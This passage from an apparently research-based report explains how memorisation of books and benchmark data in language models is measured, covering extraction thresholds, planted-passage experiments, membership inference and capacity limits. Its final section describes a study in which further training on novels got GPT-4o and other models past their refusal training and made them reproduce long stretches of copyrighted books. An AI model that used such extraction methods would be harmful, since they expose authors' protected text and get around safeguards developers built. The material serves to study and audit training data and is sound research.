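If *L* is the length of the book in characters, τ is the chosen minimum and span(*s*) is the set of characters in suffix *s*, the result is

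$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{L}\,\Bigl|\bigcup_{s:\,p(s)\ge\tau}\text{span}(s)\Bigr|$$

The union sign means each character counts only once, even if several successful suffixes contain it. Two suffixes of 200 characters that overlap by 150 cover 250 characters, not 400. Overlapping suffixes also make the test more sensitive, because a model may fail to reproduce a sentence when the prefix ends at one word but succeed when it ends a few words later.

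Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give figures for three models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Kadrey that was part of the lawsuit. The table shows how much of each book can be extracted at four minimum probabilities.

| Book and model | *p* ≥ 75% | *p* ≥ 50% | *p* ≥ 10% | *p* ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | 16.75% | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
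| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 1.69% | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 1 65B | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Pythia 12B | 0.22% | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.34% |

All six rows are for books in the model's training data. Meta trained Llama on Books3, which is also part of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. But someone who tested *Harry Potter* only on Pythia would have found almost no memorisation, and might have wrongly concluded that the book was missing from the Pile, even though anyone could search that corpus.

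Size explains part of the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B has almost six times as many weights as Pythia 12B. It can't explain all of it, because Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but yields only 25.48% of *Harry Potter* at the same minimum. A tester can't assume a procedure that works on one model will work about as well on another of similar size, even one from the same company.

For *Sandman Slim*, the differences between models are tiny and don't correspond to model size. At the strictest minimum, Pythia yields 0.22% of the book and Llama 3.1 70B yields nothing. In a novel of 100,000 words, 0.38% would be only 380 words. Some of those might be standard wording, such as the copyright notice, which models can complete even for books they weren't trained on. So the 0.38% may not be evidence of training on *Sandman Slim* at all.

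The results for most books in the study were closer to those for *Sandman Slim* than to those for *Harry Potter*. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues conclude that even the largest models don't memorise most books, in whole or in part, so a tester will probably find little memorised text from an unfamiliar book, whether or not the developer trained on it.

### Copying a book from its first line

Measuring the percentages in the table requires a copy of the book, because every window needs its own 50-token prefix from the text. A figure of 90.89% therefore doesn't mean that a user could ask Llama for *Harry Potter* and get nine-tenths of it.

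For this one book, though, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues got a nearly exact copy of the whole novel from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model only the first line of the first chapter and generated the rest by beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step instead of one. Lemley and Cooper report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the copy matched the original by 99.2% on simple measures of similarity. The same code with the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* produced hundreds of pages of that book.

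Most of the remaining differences in *Harry Potter* were in formatting and spelling. The copy in Books3 is the British edition, but the model wrote "mom" where that edition has "mum". It had presumably learned the text at least partly from an American edition elsewhere in its training data. If so, deleting the Books3 file from the corpus would not have removed the book. Meta told the court that it had removed duplicates from its data before training, but that process can miss different editions and long quotations. Such repetition makes memorisation more likely.

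Lemley and Cooper then tried a similar procedure on *Sandman Slim*, using prompts of several lengths from the opening of the book. None produced anything close to Kadrey's text. The model wrote a plausible first-person story about a man back from Hell and included the names James Stark and Sandman Slim, which were not in the prompt. It had therefore learned something about the book, but it could have picked up the names from reviews or an encyclopedia entry. A tester who took this output as proof that the book was not in the training data would be wrong.

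### How many attempts to allow

A probability can also be expressed as a number of attempts. Setting 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts, to 95% and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} \quad \text{when } p \text{ is small}$$

With the right prefix, a tester needs three attempts to be almost certain of seeing a passage that has a probability of 75%, 29 attempts for one with 10%, and 299 for one with 1%. So the last column of the table for *Harry Potter* counts every passage that the tester would almost certainly see within about 300 attempts.

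The number of tries can determine whether a tester sees a memorised passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how likely several models were to produce a well-known sentence from *The Great Gatsby* about "careless people". The probability was 35.2% for the version of Llama 1 with 30 billion weights, so the sentence would appear about once in three attempts. It would take more than 62 attempts on average to get it from Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft. Someone who tried each model ten times would have a 99% chance of seeing the sentence from Llama, but only about a 15% chance of seeing it from Phi 4.

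Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues separate what a model has memorised from what anyone could realistically get out of it by limiting the number of attempts. For illustration, they allow 100,000 attempts per passage and count a passage as extractable if it would appear at least once with 95% probability. By the formula above, the model must have at least a 0.003% chance of producing the passage on each attempt. Under this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word from Llama 3.1 70B.

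The share rises to 18.7% if the researchers count any output within five edits of the true 50-token suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The score for a passage is then the total probability of all these outputs, including the exact text. Suppose that the exact suffix has a probability of 0.001% and that three versions of it, with different commas or spellings, have 0.001% each. Their total is 0.004%, so the passage now passes the 0.003% threshold, which the exact suffix alone would not reach.

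The true near-verbatim share can't be lower than the exact share, because an exact copy also counts as a near-copy. But it is harder to calculate, since even a short passage has an enormous number of near-copies. The researchers search for the most probable ones and add up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound. At very low probabilities, the search misses so much that the reported near-verbatim share falls below the exact one.

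### Comparing a book with a later one

The budget of 100,000 attempts is a practical limit, so a passage that would take more attempts to reproduce may still be memorised. To tell whether it is, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues need to know how high a probability Llama can give to text it has never seen. They use a conformal test to find this for random samples from a large population, such as Wikipedia entries. A single book is not a random sample, so they instead do what they call a census, scoring the whole book and comparing it with one other.

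The comparison book is by the same author and was published after the model's training data ended. For example, *The Hunger Games* is paired with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a newer novel in the same series. The researchers score every window in both books, then set the threshold at the highest probability that the model gives to any suffix in the newer one. A passage in the older book that scores above this threshold is therefore more probable than anything the author's style and subject alone produced.

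The newer book, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama has almost certainly memorised. Like the contaminated Wikipedia controls, those lines would hide memorisation if they stayed in, so the researchers first remove quotations they can trace to earlier sources. They then round the highest remaining probability up to the next power of ten.

For the four pairs of books tested on Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10<sup>-27</sup> to 10<sup>-21</sup>. They are this small mostly because a suffix has 50 tokens. If all the tokens in a suffix were equally probable, a suffix probability of 10<sup>-21</sup> would mean about 38% per token, and 10<sup>-27</sup> would mean about 29%. Sustaining those probabilities for 50 tokens in a row is hard when the text is new to the model, so even such small suffix probabilities can be evidence that it was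 trained on the text. The model would need about 81% per token to reach the extraction budget.

With the threshold of 10<sup>-21</sup> for *The Da Vinci Code*, the measured share of the book rises to 68.5%.

| Standard applied to *The Da Vinci Code* | Minimum probability | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable word for word in 100,000 attempts | 0.003% | 12.3% |
| Extractable with up to five edits in 100,000 attempts | 0.003% | 18.7% |
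| Memorised, with the threshold raised 100,000-fold | 10<sup>-16</sup> | 55.6% |
| Memorised, at the matched threshold | 10<sup>-21</sup> | 68.5% |

Every row uses the same model, book and prefixes. More than half of the novel counts as memorised by the last standard but would not appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage at that standard's threshold would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts. A tester who samples text and looks for matches won't find these passages. Detecting them requires the model's probabilities, which the makers of most commercial chatbots don't fully disclose.

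### How far to trust the census

The census has no certified error rate. Its threshold comes from the most predictable passage in one comparison book, and another book by the same author might contain a more predictable one. Authors also change subjects, and an essay on recent events may be harder for a model to predict for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

Raising the threshold is a partial check on this. When the required probability was 100,000 times as high, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* fell from 68.5% to 55.6% and the figure for *The Hunger Games* from 53.3% to 46.4%. A slightly unlucky choice of comparison book could therefore change the figures, but it probably couldn't account for most of the memorisation.

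The third book is *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by the essayist Ta-Nehisi Coates, with 31.3% memorised at its own threshold and 28.4% at the stricter one. The cover page of *Expert Report of Daniel F. Spulber* (2025), a filing in the case against Meta, lists Coates as a plaintiff. The 31.3% is hard to compare with the 50 words that the experts got, because it is unclear whether the book was in the suit or whether either expert tested it. Chhabria names only a few of the plaintiffs' books in the ruling, and this isn't one of them. The two figures also measure different things, since the census counts passages that no expert could have got by prompting.

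The source of those passages is uncertain too. Much of the book consists of essays Coates had already published in *The Atlantic*, so Llama may have learned them from the web. The researchers removed earlier quotations from the comparison books but not from the books under test, so passages that Coates quotes from other writers count towards the 31.3%. The figure is good evidence that text in the book was in the training data, but weaker evidence that the book itself was.

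The fourth book, the novel *Killer Instinct*, was in Books3 like the others. Its threshold was 10<sup>-24</sup>, and only one suffix in the book scored higher. The probabilities of its other suffixes were almost indistinguishable from those of the later novel, which Llama had never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues conclude that there is effectively no evidence that the model memorised it.

The miss for *Killer Instinct* differs from the one for most of *The Da Vinci Code*, where a tester with more attempts or a better score would have found more. For *Killer Instinct*, the researchers had the weights, scored every overlapping window and used a threshold far below anything a user could reach, but found almost nothing. A different kind of prompt might reveal something, but more attempts with these prompts would not help. Training on a book can leave so little trace that, by this measure,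 the book looks just like one that was not in the training data.

### What a failed extraction implies

Lemley and Cooper say that a failed extraction doesn't necessarily rule out memorisation. They add that a text is either encoded in a model or not, regardless of whether anyone can extract it or prove it's there. Lemley once represented Meta in the Kadrey case, but by July 2026 he was no longer working for any clients. Meta would gain more from the view that a failed extraction proves the model holds no copy, so Lemley and Cooper's statement doesn't especially favour the company.

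To conclude from a failed extraction that a book was absent from the training data, a tester has to infer both that the model has not memorised the book and that it would have memorised the book if the developer had trained on it. The first inference can be wrong because a model may have memorised text that a tester can't extract in any realistic number of attempts, as with most of the memorised text of *The Da Vinci Code*. Llama memorised almost none of *Killer Instinct* even though Meta trained on it, so the second inference can also be wrong.

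It is uncertain which inference fails for *Sandman Slim*, because the novel was not in the census. Llama may have memorised more of it at probabilities well below 1%, or almost none of it. Either way, Meta trained on the novel, so a tester who inferred that it was absent from the training data would be wrong.

The four books in the census also give a rough idea of how often even a very sensitive method misses a whole book. It found clear memorisation in three of them and missed one, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate of under 1% to about 80%. If the method never flagged a book that the model hadn't seen, a miss rate of one in four would make a null result useful evidence, lowering the probability of membership from 50% to 20%. At a miss rate of 80%, the probability would fall only to about 45%.

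The upper end is probably nearer the truth for an ordinary book, because *The Da Vinci Code* and *The Hunger Games* are huge bestsellers that are likely to appear many times in a training corpus, and most books in the larger study were not memorised. However, fame is only a rough guide to how much of a book a model can reproduce. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter*, but only about an eighth of *The Da Vinci Code*, even with 100,000 attempts at each passage.

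## Planted passages and the effect of repetition

The test missed one of the four books in the census, but four books are too few to measure a miss rate, and nobody outside Meta knows how many copies of each book its corpus contained. To measure the rate, a researcher needs thousands of texts from the training data and a count of how often each appeared in it.

A public corpus such as the Pile identifies texts that a model trained on it has seen, but comparing those texts can mislead because text with many copies on the web is often also simple or formulaic. When a model reproduces a much-copied sentence, it is hard to tell whether the repetition or the simplicity is responsible. Researchers can separate the two by planting passages. They randomly choose which passages from a pool to insert into a corpus and how many times, then train a model on the result. The passages they leave out are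 ideal matched controls because chance alone determined which ones were inserted.

### How Hubble works

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) describe eight models they built in this way. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion weights and follow the design of Meta's Llama 3. Their training corpora contain 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. Each combination of model size and corpus size has a standard model, trained only on the web text, and a perturbed model, whose corpus also includes the planted texts.

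The planted texts cover the main things people worry about models memorising. They include 1,000-character passages from popular and little-read Project Gutenberg books and from recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court records, chat logs, and questions from benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The researchers randomly assigned most texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They put each copy between two ordinary documents and never split one. They also searched the web text for existing copies and removed 7,540 documents, so that a passage assigned one copy would appear about once. The planted copies make up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

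Wei and colleagues then tried to detect the passages in two ways. In the recitation test, they gave a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it exactly produced the next 100 tokens, twice the usual suffix length.

The other method is membership inference, which guesses from a model's probabilities whether a text was in the training data. The simplest version uses the loss, a measure of how surprising the model finds the text. For a text of *T* tokens,

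$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \Pr(s_t \mid s_1,\ldots,s_{t-1})$$

The tester picks a threshold and guesses that any text with a lower loss was in the training data. If training on a passage raises the typical probability of its tokens from 20% to 25%, the loss falls, but the model is still very unlikely to recite the passage.

Such tests are often judged by their AUROC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen member as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect test scores 100%. The table gives the loss test's AUROC for models trained on the 500-billion-token corpus. The book passages come from the little-read books, and the last column shows results for the standard model, which was trained on none of the planted texts.

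| Copies | Books, 8B | Biographies, 8B | MMLU, 8B | Books, 1B | Books, 8B standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| 4 | 55.6% | 65.2% | 62.8% | 50.4% | 48.6% |
| 16 | 73.2% | 89.7% | 85.7% | 55.2% | 49.5% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 73.0% | 54.0% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 54.5% |

Any departure from 50% in the last column is luck, because that model was trained on none of these passages. The passages chosen to get one copy were slightly more predictable than the ones left out, which alone gave 52.2%. The 8B model's 53.9% for a single copy is therefore hardly better than chance. On book passages, its loss test begins to beat chance at about four copies and works well by 64. Similar scores on the 1B model require roughly four times as many copies.

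More refined scores help a little. MinK%++, which uses only the least expected tokens and adjusts for the model's uncertainty at each point, reached 62.0% on book passages at four copies and 81.3% at 16. It may also have weakly detected single copies of MMLU questions, with 58.0% against 51.0% for the standard model.

On Wikipedia passages, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens showed a significant difference in loss at four copies, but no difference in exact recitation until 16. At one or four copies, the recitation test gave hits about as often for members as for passages the model had never seen, so by the odds rule a miss at those counts gives no evidence about membership.

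A text can affect a model's answers before the model can recite it. The Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens scored higher on questions from three benchmarks, PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, after a single copy of those questions appeared in the training data. In a later version of the paper, Wei and colleagues say this happens for only some test sets. Giving a short answer, or choosing the right ending out of four, is easier than producing 100 tokens in order. A benchmark maker who asks a model to recite the questions could therefore get a null result even though contamination has raised the model's score.

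### Model size, prompts and timing

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, by Carlini and colleagues, is the standard source on what makes models memorise. They found that the share of training text a model reproduces grows roughly logarithmically with the size of the model, the number of copies of the text and the length of the prompt. Each tenfold increase in copies, for example, adds a similar amount to that share. But they used existing models and corpora, so they couldn't assign the number of copies at random.

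Hubble confirms all three effects, and it tested the number of copies by random assignment. At the same number of copies, the 8B model memorised more than the 1B model on every task. The biographies show the effect of the prompt. When the prompt included everything in a biography before the missing detail, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens correctly supplied close to 100% of the details after 16 copies. It did much worse when given only the person's name. Each biography ended with a long random identifier, which the models could generate when given the rest of the biography but not when given the name alone, so a tester who tried only the name would have missed an identifier that the model had memorised.

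With the same number of copies, a text was memorised less strongly in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so memorisation depends on the text's frequency as well as its number of copies. Wei and colleagues also tested timing by training six more 1B models with the planted texts confined to part of the run. The finished model did not memorise texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised those that appeared only in the last quarter more than those spread throughout. A developer could therefore train a model on a passage hundreds of times early on and find that the finished model can't recite it.

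Popularity made little difference when the number of copies was fixed. The 1B model memorised passages from popular and little-read books about equally well, and the 8B model did only slightly better on the popular ones. If this holds for larger models, Llama 3.1 70B can recite *Harry Potter* mainly because the web has many copies and quotations of it, rather than because people discuss it so much.

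### Planting a whole benchmark

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted the test set of the MATH benchmark, 5,000 competition mathematics problems with worked solutions, in training data. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the set, then gave each model the problems and checked its final answers.

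The score counts correct answers rather than exact recitation, but for these models the two are nearly the same. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the largest model solved no more than 0.04% of them, however many copies of the originals it had trained on, so its correct answers to the originals must have come almost entirely from memory.

With up to ten copies, scores stayed close to those of a model that had never seen MATH. They rose sharply at around 100 copies and were nearly perfect at the highest numbers. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on about 7 billion, so 100 copies make up about 2% of its corpus. Relative to corpus size, that is about 90 times as frequent as the 16 copies at which Hubble's 8B model began to recite Wikipedia passages. The texts and scores differ, but one would expect a larger model to need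 less frequent repetition.

A single copy did affect the loss. To judge by how much, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss of models trained with different amounts of computation *C*:

$$\mathcal{L}(C) = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The second term shrinks as *C* grows, so *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Without contamination, *E* was 3.594, which corresponds to an average probability of about 2.7% per token. With one copy of the test set in the corpus, almost every trained model had a loss below 3.594. With 316 copies, *E* fell to 0.0347, which corresponds to an average probability of nearly 97% per token.

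One copy of a text can thus have a measurable effect on a model even if a tester can't get the model to recite any of it. But a single passage probably wouldn't have an effect of the same size. One copy of the MATH test set contains 5,000 problems and solutions in the same format, so some of the drop in loss may come from learning what MATH solutions look like. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their result seems to conflict with the poor record of membership inference, and suggest that MATH may stand out from ordinary web text. They also compared contaminated models with clean ones they had trained themselves, which an outsider testing a commercial model can't do.

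### Long solutions and random sampling

Longer solutions were harder to recite, except at the highest levels of contamination. A model has to get every token right, but it also becomes more certain as it goes, because each correct token helps it recognise the text. Schaeffer and colleagues model the loss at token *t* as *E* + *A t*<sup>−α</sup>, where *A* and α describe how quickly the model gains certainty. The probability of reproducing a solution of *T* tokens is then about

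$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right)$$

If *E* is above zero, the first term eventually dominates and *P* falls exponentially with length. Even an *E* of 0.01, which is a probability of about 99% per token, limits *P* to about 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. If *E* is close to zero, the result depends on α. When α is at most 1, *P* still falls towards zero, but more slowly. When α is above 1, the model becomes certain fast enough that *P* levels off at exp(−*A*/(α − 1)), and it can recite solutions of any length.

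Sampling temperature affects which of these cases applies, because the effective α is roughly α divided by the temperature. A model with an α of 0.8 has an effective α of 1.6 at a temperature of 0.5, which is enough to keep it reproducing the memorised text, but only 0.8 at a temperature of 1. In the experiments, scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. For models trained on 1,000 copies, going from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of an uncontaminated model. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens after the same change, and nearly all of it on solutions of 400. A tester who samples at an ordinary chat setting may therefore get a null result even from a model trained on 1,000 copies of the test set.

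Scoring errors can also hide recall. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in a widely used evaluation library that marked about 30% of MATH's reference solutions as wrong, so a model that recited every solution perfectly would have scored only about 70%.

Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect of contamination. When the researchers trained some models on up to 16 times as much new web text, the loss on MATH rose for heavily contaminated models as the new text diluted the copies. For lightly contaminated models it fell, as it normally would with more training. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set and raised it for those trained on more, perhaps because those models lost some of the solutions they had memorised.

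### Why most training text leaves nothing to recite

A model's weights can hold a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training small models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised. Each sequence of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, contained 64 × log<sub>2</sub> 2,048 = 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it took to encode the data with the model than without it. As they enlarged the dataset, this reduction rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

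For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, about the size of Llama 3.1 70B and its corpus, this gives

$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times 3.6\ \text{bits}}{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}} = \frac{2.52\times10^{11}}{1.5\times10^{13}} \approx 0.017\ \text{bits per token}$$

or less than one bit for a 50-token suffix. Reciting a suffix takes far more. Assume that a good model needs 3 bits per token to encode prose it has never seen, equivalent to an average probability of one in eight. Memorising 50 tokens then takes about 150 bits. If the model used its whole capacity for this, it could store about 1.7 billion suffixes, or 84 billion tokens, which is 0.56% of the corpus. It also needs room for grammar, facts and everything else it has learned, so the real share of distinct text should be smaller.

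The estimate of 3.6 bits comes from models with at most 20 million weights, and other researchers have reached different figures. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight and dispute that capacity grows in proportion to size. In their experiments, the number of facts a model could memorise grew exponentially with its width. But the models were tiny, memorised fewer than 50,000 facts, and were trained on each fact up to 40,000 times. The researchers also counted the table that stores a vector for each vocabulary item separately, and that table grew with the number of facts. The earlier work found that capacity fell from 2 bits per weight to 1 when models were trained on each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, so it may be lower still for text that appears only once in training.

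The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Even if all 16 bits held memorised text, under the same assumptions the model in the example could store only about 2.5% of its corpus.

Repetition can raise the share of a corpus that a model recites, because the model needs to store a passage with a thousand copies only once, but all thousand count towards the share. This may be one reason the estimates cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with all duplicates removed, recitation fell as the dataset grew, until models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. At that point, every apparent extraction was a lucky prediction, and failure to extract a passage was no evidence of whether it had been in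 the training data.

We can infer little about any particular text from capacity limits, though. A novel of 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 bits, roughly a millionth of a 70-billion-weight model's capacity, so such a model has plenty of room for *Harry Potter*. It can't hold every book, and the planting experiments suggest that the space usually goes to texts seen often or recently in training.

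### The record of membership inference

Membership inference seems the natural next step after a null result because it can detect training text that a model can't recite, but this advantage shrinks as the training set grows. Morris and colleagues found models with small training sets for which membership inference scored 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, even though the models recited none of their training text exactly.

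Some early successes on large models came from flawed tests. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff as members and later articles as non-members, so a method could score well just by detecting newer topics. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by using the Pile, which has a randomly chosen held-out portion that the Pythia models never trained on. Most methods then did barely better than guessing. Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons. The models had seen a huge amount of text only about once, and the held-out text shared so many phrases with the training text that the distinction between members and non-members was unclear. Hubble's near-random scores for single copies are consistent with the first reason, since its researchers had removed the overlapping documents.

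A stronger attack, called LiRA, accounts for some texts being easier to predict than others. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group's loss on the text is closer to the target model's. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran it on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, using reference models trained on over 20 billion tokens. It beat chance, but its AUROC stayed below 70% in practical settings. Most testers also can't run it, because they can't train dozens of copies of a commercial model.

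Morris and colleagues expect the same difficulty at larger scales. Their fitted rule predicted a score of 0.55 for a model with 1.56 billion weights trained on 171 million short texts, and they measured 0.546. That model had a capacity of about 33 bits per text. The 70-billion-weight model in the example has a capacity of about 1 bit per 64 tokens, so by this rule the loss test should be useless for an average text it has seen once.

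*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference succeeds on language models only when the tester combines evidence from multiple documents. An idealised calculation shows why combining evidence helps. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 53.9% puts the curves' centres 0.14 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of *n* independent passages multiplies that distance by √*n*, so 100 passages give an AUROC of 84% and 1,000 give 99.9%. But averaging magnifies a poor match between members and controls just as much. If the controls are slightly harder to predict than the members, enough to give an AUROC of 52.2% on a model that has seen neither, averaging 1,000 passages would raise that to 96%.

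### Reading a miss by number of copies

The same bell-curve assumption turns Hubble's AUROC scores into rough sensitivities. If *A* is the AUROC and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 5% is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - 1.645\right)$$

The table applies this to the loss test on passages from little-read books, for the models trained on 500 billion tokens. It also gives the probability that a passage was in the training data if the test doesn't flag it, assuming a 50% probability before the test.

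| Copies if a member | Sensitivity, 8B | Probability after a miss, 8B | Sensitivity, 1B | Probability after a miss, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 49.6% | 5.8% | 49.8% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 49.4% | 5.1% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 22% | 45.1% | 7.2% | 49.4% |
| 64 | 98% | 1.8% | 22% | 45.1% |
| 256 | about 100% | about 0% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

A miss on the 8B model nearly rules out that the passage appeared 64 times, but a miss on the 1B model is only very weak evidence against it. On either model, a miss provides almost no evidence about whether a passage appeared once. These results don't transfer directly to commercial models. If memorisation depends on a passage's frequency relative to the size of the training data, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens correspond to about 1,900 in 15 trillion, but a larger model would need fewer.

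A tester usually doesn't know how many copies of a passage the training data would contain if the passage was included. Suppose that, before testing the 8B model, they put the probability that the passage was absent at 50%, that it appeared once at 45%, and that it appeared 64 times at 5%. After a miss, these probabilities become 53%, 46.9% and 0.1%. The tester can nearly rule out heavy repetition, but has learned almost nothing about whether the passage appeared once or not at all.

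## GPT-4o before and after further training on novels

In the Hubble experiments, a failed test on the 8B model nearly ruled out the possibility that a passage had appeared 64 times in its training data. But nobody had trained those models to refuse requests or avoid reciting text, as developers often train commercial chatbots to do.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how much such training can hide. The researchers tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors. They gave it plot summaries of passages from each book and asked it to write prose in the author's style. GPT-4o followed the plots but wrote its own sentences, and no output matched a book for more than 26 words in a row. The field's usual minimum for counting a match as memorised is about 37 words.

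The researchers then gave GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V3.1 further training on novels. When they repeated the test on books left out of the further training, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of them. The longest unbroken spans were more than 460 words.

Before the further training, testing GPT-4o on *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman, would have given much the same result as testing it on a novel that was not in its training data. Afterwards, reproduced spans of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book. If all 81 books were in the original training data, the test before further training missed every one, so its sensitivity was below about 3.7%, with 95% confidence. A miss would then lower the probability that a book was in that data from 50% to no less than 49.1%.

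Some of the misses occur because the prompt asks the model to imitate an author, which doesn't require reciting the text. Asking for the text directly doesn't solve this, because all three models refuse to produce long excerpts from copyrighted books.

### How the coverage score works

Liu and colleagues score each book by the share of its words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five. The calculation goes as follows:

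1. Divide the book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, and collect 100 outputs for each excerpt's plot summary.
2. Find every run of five or more consecutive words that an output shares with any part of the book.
3. Discard words that the model could have copied from the summary, and keep only what still forms a run of at least five.
4. Mark the remaining words in the book, counting each word once however many outputs contain it, and divide by the book's length.

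Comparing each output with the whole book matters because the models often recited a different passage from the one described. For GPT-4o, 39.9% of the matching spans longer than 20 words came from elsewhere in the book. The standard prefix-suffix test, which accepts only the expected continuation, would have counted these as misses.

Five-word matches easily occur by chance, though, because any two novels share phrases such as "I don't know what to". To measure how much coverage arises this way, the researchers first compared pairs of unrelated books, then compared each book with the outputs the further-trained models had produced for an unrelated one.

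| Comparison | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated books | 0.90% |
| A book and outputs for an unrelated book | 11.10% |
| GPT-4o as released, 81 books | 7.36% |
| Three models after training on the same author's other books, 30 books | 35.24% |
| Three models after training on Haruki Murakami, 51 books by other authors | 48.54% |

The second chance figure is much higher than the first, probably because there is much more text to match. A novel of 120,000 words has about 300 excerpts, which produce 30,000 outputs totalling perhaps 12 million words. The released GPT-4o scored below the second chance figure, so its 7.36% doesn't mean that it recited 7% of the books.

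Chance also inflates the scores after further training. In the Murakami experiment, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. These long runs therefore made up about 2.7% of the average book. *Coraline* is an extreme case. The long runs are much better evidence of memorisation than the average coverage.

Neither chance comparison uses a novel published after the models' training ended, which would be closer to a matched control. A summary of such a novel would supply its names and events, so it might produce more accidental matches than an unrelated book does. Moderate scores are therefore hard to interpret, but accidental matches can't explain a match of several hundred words.

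### Could the further training have taught the text?

The further training changed the models' weights but didn't include the text they later recited, which suggests that they hadn't learned the text from it. In the Murakami experiment, the researchers trained the models only on Murakami's novels and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors, including *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Five other randomly chosen pairings of training and test authors gave similar results.

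The models might still have become better at predicting how novelists write, which can add short matches but not recitation on this scale. Even if a model gave every correct word a probability of 50%, which is very generous for unfamiliar prose, it would produce a given run of 460 words with a probability of less than 10<sup>-138</sup>.

The plot summaries could also be a source of the recited text, because they kept the characters' names and the order of events. If the recited text came from them, the models should have recited more when a summary was closer to the original. But across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, four measures of closeness had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match.

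The researchers also tried training GPT-4o on two other kinds of text, and tested the results on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long spans. Liu and colleagues conclude that further training works when it uses text the model learned in its original training, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels.

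That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because Woolf's novels also differ from the machine-written stories in style, vocabulary and quality. The comparison also uses only one test book. The result still shows that further training doesn't always reveal memorised text. A tester who used only the machine-written stories would have got a second null result for the test book, which the same model could reproduce at length after training on Woolf's novels.

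### Could the text have come from excerpts on the web?

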